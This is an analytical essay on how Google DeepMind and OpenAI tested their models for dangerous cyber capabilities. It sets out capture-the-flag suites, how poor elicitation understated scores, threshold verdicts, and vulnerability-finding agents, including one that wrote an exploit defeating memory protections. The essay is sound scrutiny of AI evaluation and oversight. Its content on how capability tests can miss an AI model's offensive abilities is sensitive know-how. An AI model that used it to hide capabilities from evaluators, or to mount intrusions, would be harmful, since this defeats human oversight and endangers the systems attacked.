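Google DeepMind published its first full set of dangerous-capability tests in March 2024, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, and tried them on the three sizes of Gemini 1.0. That July, the paper's lead author, Phuong (2024), described the programme and Gemini 1.5 Pro's results in a talk, *Dangerous Capability Evals*. Phuong said the hacking tests used three suites of capture-the-flag challenges, which an agent had to solve without human help.

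One of Google's test suites was InterCode-CTF, a public collection of 100 challenges from a practice site for high-school students. Google used 81 of them, and Gemini 1.0 solved 24, or about 30 percent. In the Cambridge master's thesis *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats*, Heckel (2024) notes that even the largest version, Ultra, did only marginally better than Lemur-70B-Chat, a model anyone could download. Heckel summarises Google's findings as showing minimal risk.

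Google wrote the second suite itself. Its 13 challenges cover weaknesses in websites and databases, the use of ready-made exploits, guessing and cracking passwords, and gaining administrator rights on a Linux machine. Inspect Evals, a public library of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute, reproduces them as *GDM Dangerous Capabilities*. In the Institute's version, the model types commands on one simulated computer to attack another. Four challenges include a hint to use a short list of likely passwords, so the model doesn't have to try millions. Google ran each challenge ten times and counted it as solved if the model succeeded at least once.

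The third suite came from Hack The Box, a commercial training platform for hackers. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), a later Google report, ranks this suite the hardest of the three.

For Gemini 1.5 Pro, Phuong gave only broad results, with no separate figures for hacking. Scores on most of the dangerous-capability tests, which also covered persuasion, self-proliferation and reasoning about oneself, rose by about 20 percent between Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two or three months apart. A few weeks of deliberate elicitation then added roughly another 30 percent. The talk does not make clear whether these are percentages of the old score or percentage points. Phuong thought the trend was "really steep" and that Google needed harder tests.

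### Testing for vulnerability detection

Very little in these suites resembled the search of SQLite. Of the 100 original InterCode-CTF challenges, only four were about binary exploitation, the category that includes memory flaws. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) removed the challenges that could no longer work, leaving one of those four, and reports that Google had removed the same challenges. The others cover general computer skills, cryptography, reverse engineering, digital forensics and websites. Google's own 13 challenges involve breaking into badly secured systems, where an attacker can often use a known weakness.

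The March 2024 paper also tested vulnerability detection, but as a classification exercise. The model classified pieces of code as vulnerable or not, and code changes as security fixes or not. A short extract often doesn't contain enough information to decide. In `seriesBestIndex`, for example, subtracting 1 from a column number is harmless unless the column number can be −1, and the comment that explains this special value is in a different part of SQLite's source. Big Sleep could look up that comment, but a model given only the function would have had to recall the special value from training or infer it from the assertion.

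Classification tests can also overstate a model's ability, because a model that answers yes or no will sometimes be right by luck. Partly for this reason, Glazunov and Brand preferred tests that require the model to cause a crash. They regarded precision as crucial in security work, and thought fuzzing had become much more widely used than tools that only inspect code partly because a fuzzer produces an input that reproduces the fault.

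### How much did elicitation matter?

A month after the SQLite announcement, Turtayev and colleagues at the research group Palisade showed how much the same model's score on InterCode-CTF could vary. In their basic setup, OpenAI's GPT-4o had ten actions and one attempt per challenge. It solved 30 percent of 85 challenges, about the same as Gemini 1.0 in Google's tests.

Turtayev and colleagues then installed the programs and code libraries that the model kept trying to use, and let it see its full history of commands and results. They had it write out its reasoning before each command and make a plan partway through. With up to 30 turns and five attempts, GPT-4o solved 79 of the 85. Using a stronger model, o1-preview, for the planning step raised the total to 81, or 95 percent. None of the techniques was new, and they concluded that earlier studies, including Google's, had not measured the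 full extent of models' abilities.

The researchers did not retest Gemini, so their result does not show what Gemini 1.0 or 1.5 would have scored. Some of the answers may also have been in the training data for OpenAI's models. When the researchers told an agent to submit answers without solving the challenges, it got nine right, though seven of those were easy enough to solve in a turn or two. Even if all nine were memorized, most of the gain would remain.

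Google's safety researchers knew about the problem. According to Turtayev and colleagues, the March 2024 paper had reported that agents often considered the right action but did not rank it first. Phuong described one way to measure such near misses. A person picks the best of several actions the model proposes, and the testers record how much of this help the model needs to finish. The aim was to estimate how far a model was from success, and so when a later model would succeed.

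### A verdict that Google does not seem to have published

In late 2024 Google had thresholds for cyber risk but was still preparing to apply them. In the first version of its framework, published that May, Google called the rules exploratory and aimed to have them in place by early 2025. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024), in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, wrote that the severe risks were "beyond the reach of present-day models". That included Gemini 1.5 Pro, but the claim was a general one about all models and all types of risk, and the article gives no test results for any model.

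The following February, Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) announced that the company had put the framework into practice "for evaluating frontier models such as Gemini 2.0". That wording does not rule out an earlier assessment of Gemini 1.5 Pro, perhaps an internal one. But Google does not seem to have published a formal verdict on that model, so the SQLite discovery could at most cast doubt on the general assurance from May.

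The tests available at the time could at most have supported a firm verdict that a model was not dangerous. Phuong said in July that they were "definitely not at the threshold" where drastic action would be justified, and that very difficult cyber tests were missing. A model that failed high-school exercises despite proper elicitation was presumably nowhere near automating attacks on organisations. If a model passed every test, Google would have needed another one to reach a verdict. There was some urgency because forecasters Google had consulted in late 2023 expected models to reach some of the critical levels in 2025 or 2027.

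### The tests side by side

Google measured Gemini 1.5 Pro in three ways within a year. The safety column below covers Google's own 13 challenges, whose rules are the best documented.

| | Big Sleep on SQLite | Naptime on Meta's tests | Safety team's challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Find an unfixed flaw in a large, real program | Exploit or crash a small program written for the test | Break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden string |
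| Starting hints | The message and diff of a recent commit | The program is small and certain to contain a flaw | The system is certain to have a way in; password lists for four challenges |
| Tools | Code browser and debugger, on a version of SQLite with safety checks switched on | Code browser, debugger and Python | A command line |
| Attempts | Unpublished | Up to 40, usually of 16 steps each | 10 |
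| What counted as success | A crash, which researchers then analysed | A crash or an impossible score, confirmed automatically | The hidden string, at least once |

The safety team's challenges were harder in one respect, because the agent had to reach a goal and got no credit for a crash alone. Big Sleep could stop at a crash, which is only the second of the four steps from a line of bad code to an intrusion. But Big Sleep had to look for an unknown flaw in software that skilled people maintain and test, with no assurance that there was one to find. A model could plausibly do well at either task and badly at the other.

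The difference in tools matters more for the safety assessment. Project Zero built its harness for one job and refined it for more than a year, while the safety team's agent used a general-purpose command line for tasks involving passwords, websites and Linux permissions. Google's framework counted any ability that foreseeable scaffolding could bring out, so Naptime's June results were relevant to an assessment of Gemini 1.5 Pro's cyber risk. They were also a better guide to the SQLite discovery in October than the capture-the-flag scores were, because they came from the same model with nearly the same tools and concerned the same class of flaw. Yet Phuong's account of Google's cyber tests, a month after Naptime's publication, included only the capture-the-flag suites.

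## How did Google's verdicts change as its agents found more bugs?

From mid-2025, Google published a cyber verdict with nearly every major Gemini model. For more than a year, each verdict was that the model had crossed the alert threshold but had not reached the CCL. Over that time, Google's agents went from finding single flaws to finding batches of them, and in July 2026 one of its models built a working exploit against one of Google's own services. Google did not change its verdict until October 2026, for Gemini 4 Argon.

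| Date | Showcase | Verdict on cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | | Gemini 2.5 Pro: alert threshold met, CCL not reached |
| July 2025 | Big Sleep finds CVE-2025-6965 in SQLite | |
| August 2025 | Big Sleep's first batch of 20 flaws | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think: alert threshold met, CCL not reached |
| October 2025 | CodeMender's 72 fixes | |
| November 2025 | Big Sleep's five WebKit flaws | Gemini 3 Pro: alert threshold met, CCL not reached |
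| February 2026 | | Gemini 3.1 Pro: alert threshold met, CCL not reached |
| May 2026 | | Gemini 3.5 Flash: CCL not reached |
| July 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber finds flaws in Google's systems and exploits one | Gemini 3.6 Flash: CCL not reached |
| August 2026 | | Gemini 3.7 Flash: alert threshold met, CCL not reached |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon finds a critical flaw in hospital software | Gemini 4 Argon: cannot rule out the CCL |
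| October 2026 | Google presents Gemini 4 Carbon as "state-of-the-art" in cybersecurity | |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed the alert threshold before Google announced the SQLite flaw in July 2025, so the flaw's discovery cannot have triggered the alert.

### Big Sleep and CodeMender in 2025

CVE-2025-6965 affected SQLite versions before 3.50.2. A query with more aggregate terms (such as sums and counts) than available columns could corrupt memory. Google says its threat intelligence analysts had seen signs that attackers were preparing to use an unknown flaw, but could not identify it. They passed the clues to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to find the flaw.

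The people running Big Sleep therefore knew there was something to find, which they had not known in 2024. How much this helped depends on how specific the clues were. If the clues pointed only to SQLite, the agent still had a large program to search, but if they pointed to one part of SQLite, people had already done much of the searching. The episode is good evidence that the agent is useful to a company that knows as much about attackers as Google does. It is weaker evidence of what attackers could do with the same model, since someone looking for a new zero-day has no such clues.

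In August 2025 Google announced 20 more flaws Big Sleep had found, mostly in open-source software such as the video library FFmpeg and the image editor ImageMagick. A human expert checked each report before Google sent it, but Google said the agent had found and reproduced every flaw without human help.

That October, Popa and Flynn introduced CodeMender, an agent that repairs flaws. It combined Gemini's Deep Think models, which use more computation to reason before they answer, with a debugger, a source code browser, fuzzing and other program analysis tools. The agent looked for the root cause of a flaw, wrote a patch and tested whether the patch broke anything else. Human researchers reviewed every patch. In six months the team contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, some as large as 4.5 million lines of code.

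The 72 fixes may not correspond to 72 new vulnerabilities, because some of CodeMender's work is preventive. In libwebp, for instance, it added annotations that make the compiler insert bounds checks, so that an overflow stops the program instead of overwriting memory. Unlike most of Google's showcases, the announcement names the kind of model inside the agent. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), published two months earlier, gave that model the usual verdict.

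### How Google tested Gemini 3 Pro

Google explained its verdict on Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025, in more detail than its verdicts on the models just before and after it. The aim of the tests was to estimate how much the model would reduce the average cost of a high-impact attack. From its study of past attacks, Google identified four skills that an attacker would need:

- reconnaissance, which means finding and researching information about a target;
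- tool development, which means writing software for an attack;
- tool usage, which means using common and specialised tools for routine steps;
- operational security, which means staying hidden during and after the operation.

Google calls the resulting tests its "key skills" benchmark. It has two sets of challenges, both developed with the same outside firm.

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
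| Size | 50 challenges, 12 of them hard | 13 challenges |
| Typical task | One difficult step, such as writing an exploit for a known vulnerability | Several stages in a row, such as reconnaissance, an exploit, mapping the network, and a second exploit |
| Gemini 2.5 models | 6 of the 12 hard challenges | |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 11 of the 12 hard challenges | 0 of 13 |

The first set appears to be the same 50 challenges of which an experimental Gemini 2.0 Flash had solved 11, including easy ones. By November 2025, the set was close to the limit of what it could measure. Gemini 3 Pro would have solved nine of the hard challenges even without the two it solved through unintended shortcuts. Google had commissioned the second set because it expected the first to become inadequate.

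These results are generous to the model, because one success in 10 to 200 attempts counted as solving a challenge. Google varied the number of attempts with the model and the difficulty. A model that succeeds in 2 percent of its attempts at a challenge has about an 18 percent chance of solving it in 10 attempts and a 98 percent chance in 200. "Solved" can therefore mean that the model succeeds reliably or very rarely. This rule is sensible for a safety test, because an attacker can also try many times. But it makes the jump from 6 to 11 harder to interpret, since a model can gain points by becoming more reliable, acquiring a new ability, or having more attempts.

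Google's outside testers reached a similar but less precise conclusion. They found Gemini 3 Pro was faster than people at some tasks, including well-defined tool use and basic reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). It did better on easy tasks than on hard ones.

Google also retired the other cyber tests from its earlier model cards because they added "little signal" to the new benchmark. These presumably included the three capture-the-flag suites it had used since Gemini 1.0. Their loss mattered little for measuring danger, because Palisade had already brought an OpenAI agent to 95 percent on one of the suites, and a test that every strong model passes cannot separate a safe model from a dangerous one. But it also ended the only series of scores that ran from Gemini 1.0 onwards, so nobody can use the published results to plot Google's progress in hacking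 on one scale.

### Whether any task required an unknown flaw

None of the tasks that Google describes required the model to find an unknown flaw in real software. The example for the first set is an exploit for a known vulnerability. The second set includes exploitation at two stages, but in simulated environments whose designers knew where the weaknesses were. A model may still have to discover those weaknesses, so the challenges test some of the ability that Big Sleep relies on, but not the ability to search a large, well-maintained program that may have no flaws. The four key skills also do not include a separate category for finding vulnerabilities.

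One practical reason for this gap is that a test needs an answer key, and nobody has one for undiscovered flaws. A challenge that asks a model to find a hidden string always gives a clear result, but if a model finds no flaws in SQLite, the model could be weak or SQLite could be sound. Google could also point out that many damaging attacks use flaws that are already public, and that its model of attack costs divides those costs among several phases.

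The first reason became less convincing in July 2026, when Google described two tests that come much closer to measuring the missing ability. The Big Sleep team built one from critical, hard-to-find vulnerabilities in programs such as Chrome and Safari. The other used the system that scans new changes to Chrome's code. Google had not disclosed the vulnerabilities in the second test, so it had an answer key that no model could have learned in training. Google published the results in its announcement of a security product, and its model cards from the same summer do not mention either test.

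### What the 13 failures could show

Google relied heavily on the second set for its verdict on Gemini 3 Pro. The model had exceeded the alert threshold on the first set, but Google wrote that preliminary results from the second "confirm" that it was still below the CCL.

Gemini 3 Pro solved none of the 13 scenarios, probably because most of them contained at least one stage that it could hardly ever complete. A model that gets through each stage of a four-stage scenario 60 percent of the time would complete the whole scenario in about 13 percent of its attempts (0.6⁴), which gives it a 75 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. A model that was decent at every stage should therefore have solved several of the scenarios.

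It is weaker evidence about the CCL, which concerns how much a model helps attackers. A scenario counts as a failure if the model gets stuck at any stage, even the last, but a human attacker using the model would step in at that point. A model that did three of the four stages quickly and cheaply might save the attacker most of the work and still score zero. Google had removed its separate level for autonomous attacks two months earlier, and was now using a test of autonomy to help assess uplift. The 12 hard challenges in the first set, which each isolate one bottleneck, are arguably more direct evidence of uplift, and the model did very well on them.

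Google's experts reviewed all the results before making the decision rather than applying the scores mechanically, and they may have seen how far the model got in each scenario. A table showing the model's partial progress by stage would have let outsiders judge whether a moderately skilled attacker could remove the remaining obstacles.

Google's switch to judging expected harm changed its result for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had crossed that alert threshold under the old framework, but Gemini 3 Pro did not cross it under the new one. Google's models crossed the cyberattack alert threshold under both versions, so the verdict on Gemini 3 Pro does not seem to depend on the rewording alone.

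### The later Gemini 3 models

An alert changes how much testing later models need. Google usually assumes that if a model stays below the alert threshold, no model developed before the next round of testing will reach the CCL. It can no longer assume this once a model has crossed the threshold.

The company therefore did extra cyber tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that the model was better at cyber tasks than Gemini 3 Pro but did not provide the uplift that the CCL requires. The card gives no scores for these tests. It also reports that Deep Think mode performed "considerably worse" than the ordinary mode once the testers accounted for the cost of computation. Counting that cost makes sense if the danger is cheaper attacks, because attackers also have to pay for computation. It makes less sense for a state-backed group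 that would pay any reasonable price for a single exploit, but Deep Think showed no sign of greater ability even with a lot of computation.

For its smaller, cheaper Flash models, Google mostly reused its verdicts on other models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* relied on the results for Gemini 3 Pro, arguing that Flash was less capable. Google could not use that argument for long. In May, *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) instead argued that the new model had no "material increases in performance" over Gemini 3.1 Pro in the areas Google's framework covers. *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) repeated this argument two months later, and also includes the following scores on general programming tests.

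| Test | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 (long software tasks) | 12% | 37% | 49% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (varied programming tasks) | 54.2% | 55.1% | 58.7% |
| Terminal-bench 2.1 (tasks on a command line) | 73.8% | 76.2% | 78.0% |

The gains were small on two of the three tests, which supports Google's argument. But on the third, which measures long software tasks, the score quadrupled between Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash, and searching a large program for flaws is a long software task. Programming scores are only indirect evidence of hacking ability, and Google did not rely on the comparison alone. It ran additional cyber tests on both Flash models and found each below the CCL, though neither model card gives the results.

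In August, Google fully evaluated Gemini 3.7 Flash under version 3.1 of its framework and gave it a separate safety report. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) records that the model met the alert threshold but not the CCL. In September, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) relied on that evaluation.

In July 2026, Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, said that no model had yet reached a critical level. She made the remark in an interview about a programme to prevent and detect biological threats, according to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons*. She also described a general company policy of not launching a model at a critical level without appropriate safeguards, but the article does not mention cyberattacks. Her remark is consistent with the cyber verdicts Google had published by then but adds no evidence for them.

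### Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber

On 21 July 2026, the day it released Gemini 3.6 Flash, Google also announced a model for finding vulnerabilities. *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, 2026) explains that Google fine-tuned Gemini 3.5 Flash (trained it further on specialised examples) to find, confirm and patch flaws. CodeMender calls the model several times to explore many routes through a program, then combines the findings into one report. Because each call is cheap, several can cost less than one call to a much larger model.

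The new model did significantly better than Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash on the Big Sleep team's evaluation, and it found more flaws than its parent model in Chrome's V8 component. In Google's own cloud systems, it took two hours to find flaws in public interfaces that would let an outsider run code remotely, as well as a memory flaw in a sensitive production service. It then wrote an exploit that Popa and Flynn call "100% reliable".

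That exploit got past two standard defences. One, address space layout randomization, puts a program's contents in unpredictable places in memory, so an attacker does not know where to find them. The other prevents any region of memory from being both writable and executable, so an attacker cannot simply write new instructions and run them. Defeating both is normal work for a skilled exploit developer but well beyond an amateur. The result therefore covers three of the four steps from a flaw to an intrusion, one more than the 2024 SQLite discovery. However, Google's engineers chose the target, and as insiders they may have given the model access or information that an attacker would lack.

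Popa and Flynn do not say whether Flash Cyber had reached the CCL. By late November 2026, Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index included a card for Gemini 3.5 Flash but none for Flash Cyber. A likely explanation is that Google planned to give the model only to governments and trusted partners, through CodeMender. Axios reports that Google's framework classes this kind of restricted access as "low-risk". Under version 3.1, such releases can go ahead without the assessment that a public launch needs.

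The exemption is reasonable as a rule about releases, because a few vetted organisations are much less likely to misuse a model than the general public is. But it does not show whether Flash Cyber reaches a CCL, because Google defines a CCL by what a model could do without safeguards, and restricting access is a safeguard. The verdict on the parent model does not show this either, because Google fine-tuned Flash Cyber to be better than its parent at this work and reported that it was.

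Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, had foreseen the problem in April 2025. Fortune reported that Google had said it would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family". Bankston worried that Google might then not publish separate results for fine-tuned versions, including those for cybersecurity, even though these can behave very differently from the original model.

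### Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon

Google also gave Gemini 4 Argon to defenders first. Developers, businesses and consumers would get it later, according to *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026). *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on 1 October that Google said the model had found a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals use worldwide.

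Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes the conditions of the scheme that gave the defenders access. Google checks the background of each organisation that applies. Members may use the models for tasks such as reverse engineering, malware analysis and authorised attack simulations, but only for defence or academic research. They must limit access to their internal security teams, keep track of who uses the models, and not share or resell access.

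Google gave its verdict in October, writing that it could not rule out that Argon had reached the cyber CCL. Argon had completed all 12 end-to-end attack scenarios in Google's tests, while the previous generation had completed 5.

The scores of 5 and 12 are safer to compare with each other than with Gemini 3 Pro's 0 of 13, because both come from the same tests. The number of scenarios had changed since Gemini 3 Pro's result, and Google may have dropped one, replaced several or revised the whole set. The apparent rise from zero to a perfect score in eleven months may therefore partly reflect different tests.

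Google had placed every Gemini 3 model for which it published a verdict below the CCL. If one of those models completed 5 whole attacks, then a model could stay below the threshold without failing every scenario, even though Google had cited Gemini 3 Pro's failures as confirmation that it was below. The boundary would lie somewhere between 5 and 12 scenarios, and Google's experts would have had to use judgement to place it.

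Argon's perfect score also explains why Google's verdict was "cannot rule out", which is a weaker conclusion than "reached". Google could no longer cite failure on a difficult test as a reason to think the model was below the threshold. But the results could not show how far Argon's abilities exceeded the test, or how much additional harm attackers would do with its help. Phuong had said in 2024 that Google needed harder tests, and Google needed them again by October 2026.

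Google can also withdraw such a label. It initially could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the CCL for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then concluded after further analysis that the model had not. The label requires safeguards until Google withdraws it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) therefore has sections on how well the safeguards cover cyber misuse and resist jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals.

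Popa, who had co-written the announcements of CodeMender and Flash Cyber, also co-wrote *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), the public introduction to Argon's safety work.

On 28 October, two weeks after that introduction, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented Carbon as Google's strongest model, with "state-of-the-art cybersecurity". By late November, Google DeepMind's index had no card for Carbon, although it included a card dated 5 November for a different model. Google may still have assessed Carbon and published the assessment elsewhere, or not yet published it. But since Google could not rule out the CCL for Argon, it would need new evidence to rule it out for a model it calls stronger.

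## Why did OpenAI launch a bug-finding agent on a model rated below High?

OpenAI has often named the model behind a discovery, which makes its discoveries easier to compare with its safety verdicts than Google's are. According to The Hacker News (2026), OpenAI opened a private beta in October 2025 of Aardvark, an agent that searches software projects for flaws. The agent ran on GPT-5, which OpenAI had judged two months earlier to be below High, the lower of its two cyber thresholds.

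OpenAI's framework allowed the launch because it requires special cyber safeguards only for models rated High or above. It is less clear whether Aardvark's results should have changed the rating. OpenAI's tests mainly measured whether GPT-5 could carry out an attack, which it usually could not, whereas Aardvark only had to find flaws in code that it could read in full. OpenAI largely kept these two kinds of evidence separate until September 2026, when it cited newly discovered flaws as grounds for rating GPT-6 Astra as Critical.

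### How Aardvark searches a program

OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* describes four stages in the agent's work. Aardvark first reads a project's whole repository, which contains its source code and history of changes, and writes a threat model of what the project is for and what it needs to protect. It then checks each new commit against the threat model and the rest of the code. If it suspects a flaw, it tries to trigger the flaw in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a crash does no harm. Finally, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, writes a patch, which Aardvark scans and a person reviews.

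Big Sleep also started from commits when it searched SQLite, but it used them as hints about flaws elsewhere. Aardvark mostly checks whether a change has introduced a flaw, although it also goes through old commits when a customer first connects a project.

OpenAI tested Aardvark on "golden" repositories containing known flaws, some of them planted. The agent found 92 percent of the flaws. That figure is its recall, the share of real flaws it finds, and doesn't measure how many false alarms it raises. False alarms matter because most commits are harmless. OpenAI estimates that about 1.2 percent of commits introduce bugs, or 120 in every 10,000. A tool with 92 percent recall would find about 110 of those. If it also wrongly flagged 5 percent of the other 9,880 commits, it would raise 494 false alarms, and about four out of five of its reports would be wrong. The sandbox stage is meant to remove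 false alarms, but OpenAI did not publish how many remained.

Ten of the flaws Aardvark found in open-source projects had received CVE numbers by the launch. OpenAI's announcement does not name the projects, rate the flaws or mention any working exploits. It is good evidence that Aardvark can find and trigger flaws, the first two steps toward an intrusion, but not that it can carry out the later steps.

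### What the tests of GPT-5 measured

For GPT-5's August 2025 system card, OpenAI tested the model on more than 100 public capture-the-flag challenges at high-school, college and professional level. The model had a Linux machine with common hacking tools and made 16 attempts at each challenge. From these, OpenAI estimated how often it would succeed at least once in 12 attempts. It did about as well as o3, an earlier reasoning model.

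GPT-5 did worse on OpenAI's cyber range, a simulated network where the model must plan and complete a whole operation. The range had five scenarios, with 30 attempts at each. The main version of GPT-5 solved none of them unaided and occasionally solved two of the easier ones when given a rough plan. A smaller version, GPT-5-thinking-mini, solved one easy scenario unaided in two of its 30 attempts and did much better with hints. OpenAI thought the smaller model did better probably because the larger one's attempts were typically shorter. If so, the larger model's score partly reflected how long it worked as well as what it could do.

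Pattern Labs, the company behind the 50 challenges that Google used, ran the outside tests. GPT-5 solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Its average success rate was lowest on discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities, at 35 percent. Pattern Labs concluded that GPT-5 would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. The card also says, using the wording of the High threshold, that GPT-5 does not automate attacks on reasonably hardened targets or enable "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities".

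Aardvark's ten CVEs cast some doubt on the part of that sentence about discovery. They aren't evidence about exploitation, and the count doesn't show whether the flaws would have been useful in a real operation. The two setups also differed a great deal. Pattern Labs gave GPT-5 50 turns per challenge, while Aardvark was a purpose-built pipeline that had been running for several months on OpenAI's own code and that of its partners.

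Evidence that the setup mattered appeared within days of the August verdict. XBOW, a company that sells an automated hacking platform, replaced the mixture of Anthropic and Google models in its agent with GPT-5. *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (de Moor and Ziegler, 2025) reports that the agent's pass rate on an internal benchmark rose from 55 to 79 percent. When XBOW repeated a live demonstration against real systems, the agent hacked nearly twice as many targets in the same time. XBOW was advertising its product, so the size of the gain deserves some scepticism. XBOW had also found o3 to be of little use in its platform, although OpenAI's tests had put o3 and GPT-5 roughly level. A weak harness can hide a difference between two models as well as lower both their scores.

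That November, Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025), of Palisade, reported entering GPT-5 in one of the year's hardest capture-the-flag competitions. It finished 25th, ahead of 93 percent of the human competitors and one place behind the team ranked third in the world. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5 scored 27 percent on capture-the-flag challenges. The challenges were different, so both results can be right, but together they suggest that 27 percent underestimated the model's hacking skill. OpenAI's system card describes its scores as likely lower bounds.

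None of this shows that GPT-5 reached the High threshold, because solving competition puzzles and hacking websites falls short of automating attacks on defended networks. But the August tests were better evidence that GPT-5 could not run an attack than that it could not find useful flaws.

### From 27 to 76 percent

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in November 2025, scored 76 percent on the capture-the-flag challenges. Much of the gain came from a feature called compaction, which lets a model keep working after it fills its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. OpenAI let it use up to ten context windows in these tests.

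Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, did not have time to make full use of the feature. It found GPT-5.1-Codex-Max no better than GPT-5 and perhaps slightly worse. The new model solved 9 of 17 medium challenges and none of the 6 hard ones, while GPT-5 solved 11 medium challenges and 1 hard one. In another set of tests, the new model was nearly three times as good as its predecessor.

OpenAI still rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High, now based on three tests: professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, an expanded cyber range, and CVE-Bench, a public benchmark in which a model must find and exploit real flaws in web applications. OpenAI ran 34 of CVE-Bench's 40 challenges and withheld the source code and any description of the flaw. The model did well, but OpenAI judged it too inconsistent, reasoning that a pattern of even occasional mistakes is incompatible with operations at scale.

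This is a good reason to doubt that a model could attack live systems, where a clumsy attempt may alert the defenders, but a poor reason to doubt that it could find flaws in published code. Someone who searches an open-source program on their own computer can fail a hundred times without anyone noticing, and pays only for the computation. Aardvark works under these conditions, and so would an attacker looking for a zero-day.

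OpenAI seems to have been aware of the gap. It said in its November card that it was working on more tests of whether a model can discover "advanced and operationally critical vulnerabilities". The Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews the evidence, recommended harder cyber tests and asked OpenAI to consider ways of evaluating harm other than the two in its framework. The card's section on preparing for High mentions Aardvark, but as an example of help for defenders.

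On 10 December, OpenAI warned that it expected the trend to continue and said it would plan as though each new model could reach High. In Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, OpenAI's Fouad Matin said the main reason was the models' ability to work for long periods. He added that defenders would easily catch the brute-force attacks this ability makes possible.

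### A discovery and a verdict in one announcement

Eight days later, OpenAI published *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025), which describes how Andrew MacPherson, a security engineer at the company Privy, found previously unknown vulnerabilities in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. The same announcement states that GPT-5.2-Codex does not reach High.

The two claims are about different models. MacPherson used the older GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, along with other coding agents. But OpenAI had also rated that model below High and described the new one as stronger, so the difference in models does little to reconcile the claims.

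MacPherson's own part in the work matters more. He was studying a critical React flaw that had become public the week before. He first asked the model to explain what the patch had fixed, then prompted it many more times, but neither approach worked. He then led it through the steps a human researcher would take, including setting up a test environment and fuzzing the software. The model noticed odd behaviour, which led to the new flaws within a week. An expert using a model had found something valuable, quite possibly faster than he would have alone. But OpenAI's framework says a model rated High must automate discovery and exploitation, and this model had failed at discovery until a person directed it through the steps. On that reading, the discovery is compatible with a rating below High.

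### Was the first High rating a finding?

OpenAI treated its new model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High for cybersecurity as a precaution. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), from 5 February, records that OpenAI did not have "definitive evidence" that the model had reached the threshold. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was less careful in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), where he called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity".

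OpenAI was cautious because it regarded passing all three tests as necessary for High but not sufficient. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, so it might or might not have been High. The results leave some doubt about how much had changed since GPT-5.2-Codex.

| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: CVE-Bench | 87% | 90% |
| OpenAI: cyber range, scenarios solved out of 15 | 8 | 12 |
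| Irregular: simulated network attacks | 68% | 86% |
| Irregular: vulnerability research and exploitation | 75% | 72% |
| Irregular: evading detection | 52% | 53% |

The two models did equally well on the professional capture-the-flag challenges. OpenAI says GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on consistency, which CVE-Bench was meant to measure. If the CVE-Bench score alone decided the rating, the cutoff was between 87 and 90 percent. With 34 challenges and three attempts at each, that gap is about three attempts out of 102.

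The improvement on the cyber range was much clearer. In one scenario, OpenAI had expected the model to look up a vulnerability published in 2025. GPT-5.3-Codex had no web access, but it found the flaw by probing the service and exploited it. This is closer to Aardvark's work than anything in the GPT-5 card, though rediscovering a known flaw in a test network is not the same as finding a zero-day. However, the model failed the scenarios that depended most on avoiding detection, and it solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long, multi-stage attacks.

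OpenAI did not base any of its published reasoning on vulnerabilities in real software. It mentions Aardvark in this card too, but again only among the measures to help defenders.

### What Codex Security found

On 5 March 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) extended the High safeguards to a general-purpose model for the first time. The next day, OpenAI renamed Aardvark as Codex Security and opened it to paying customers. OpenAI was now selling a bug-finder while treating its leading models as High, whereas the previous autumn it had launched the agent on a model rated below High.

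OpenAI reports that in the 30 days before the relaunch, the agent scanned more than 1.2 million commits in beta customers' projects and identified 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity problems. These are the agent's own classifications, and OpenAI does not say how many of the problems people confirmed. During the beta, false positives fell by more than half, and findings with an exaggerated severity fell by more than 90 percent. Without the starting rates, these percentages show that the tool improved but not how reliable it became.

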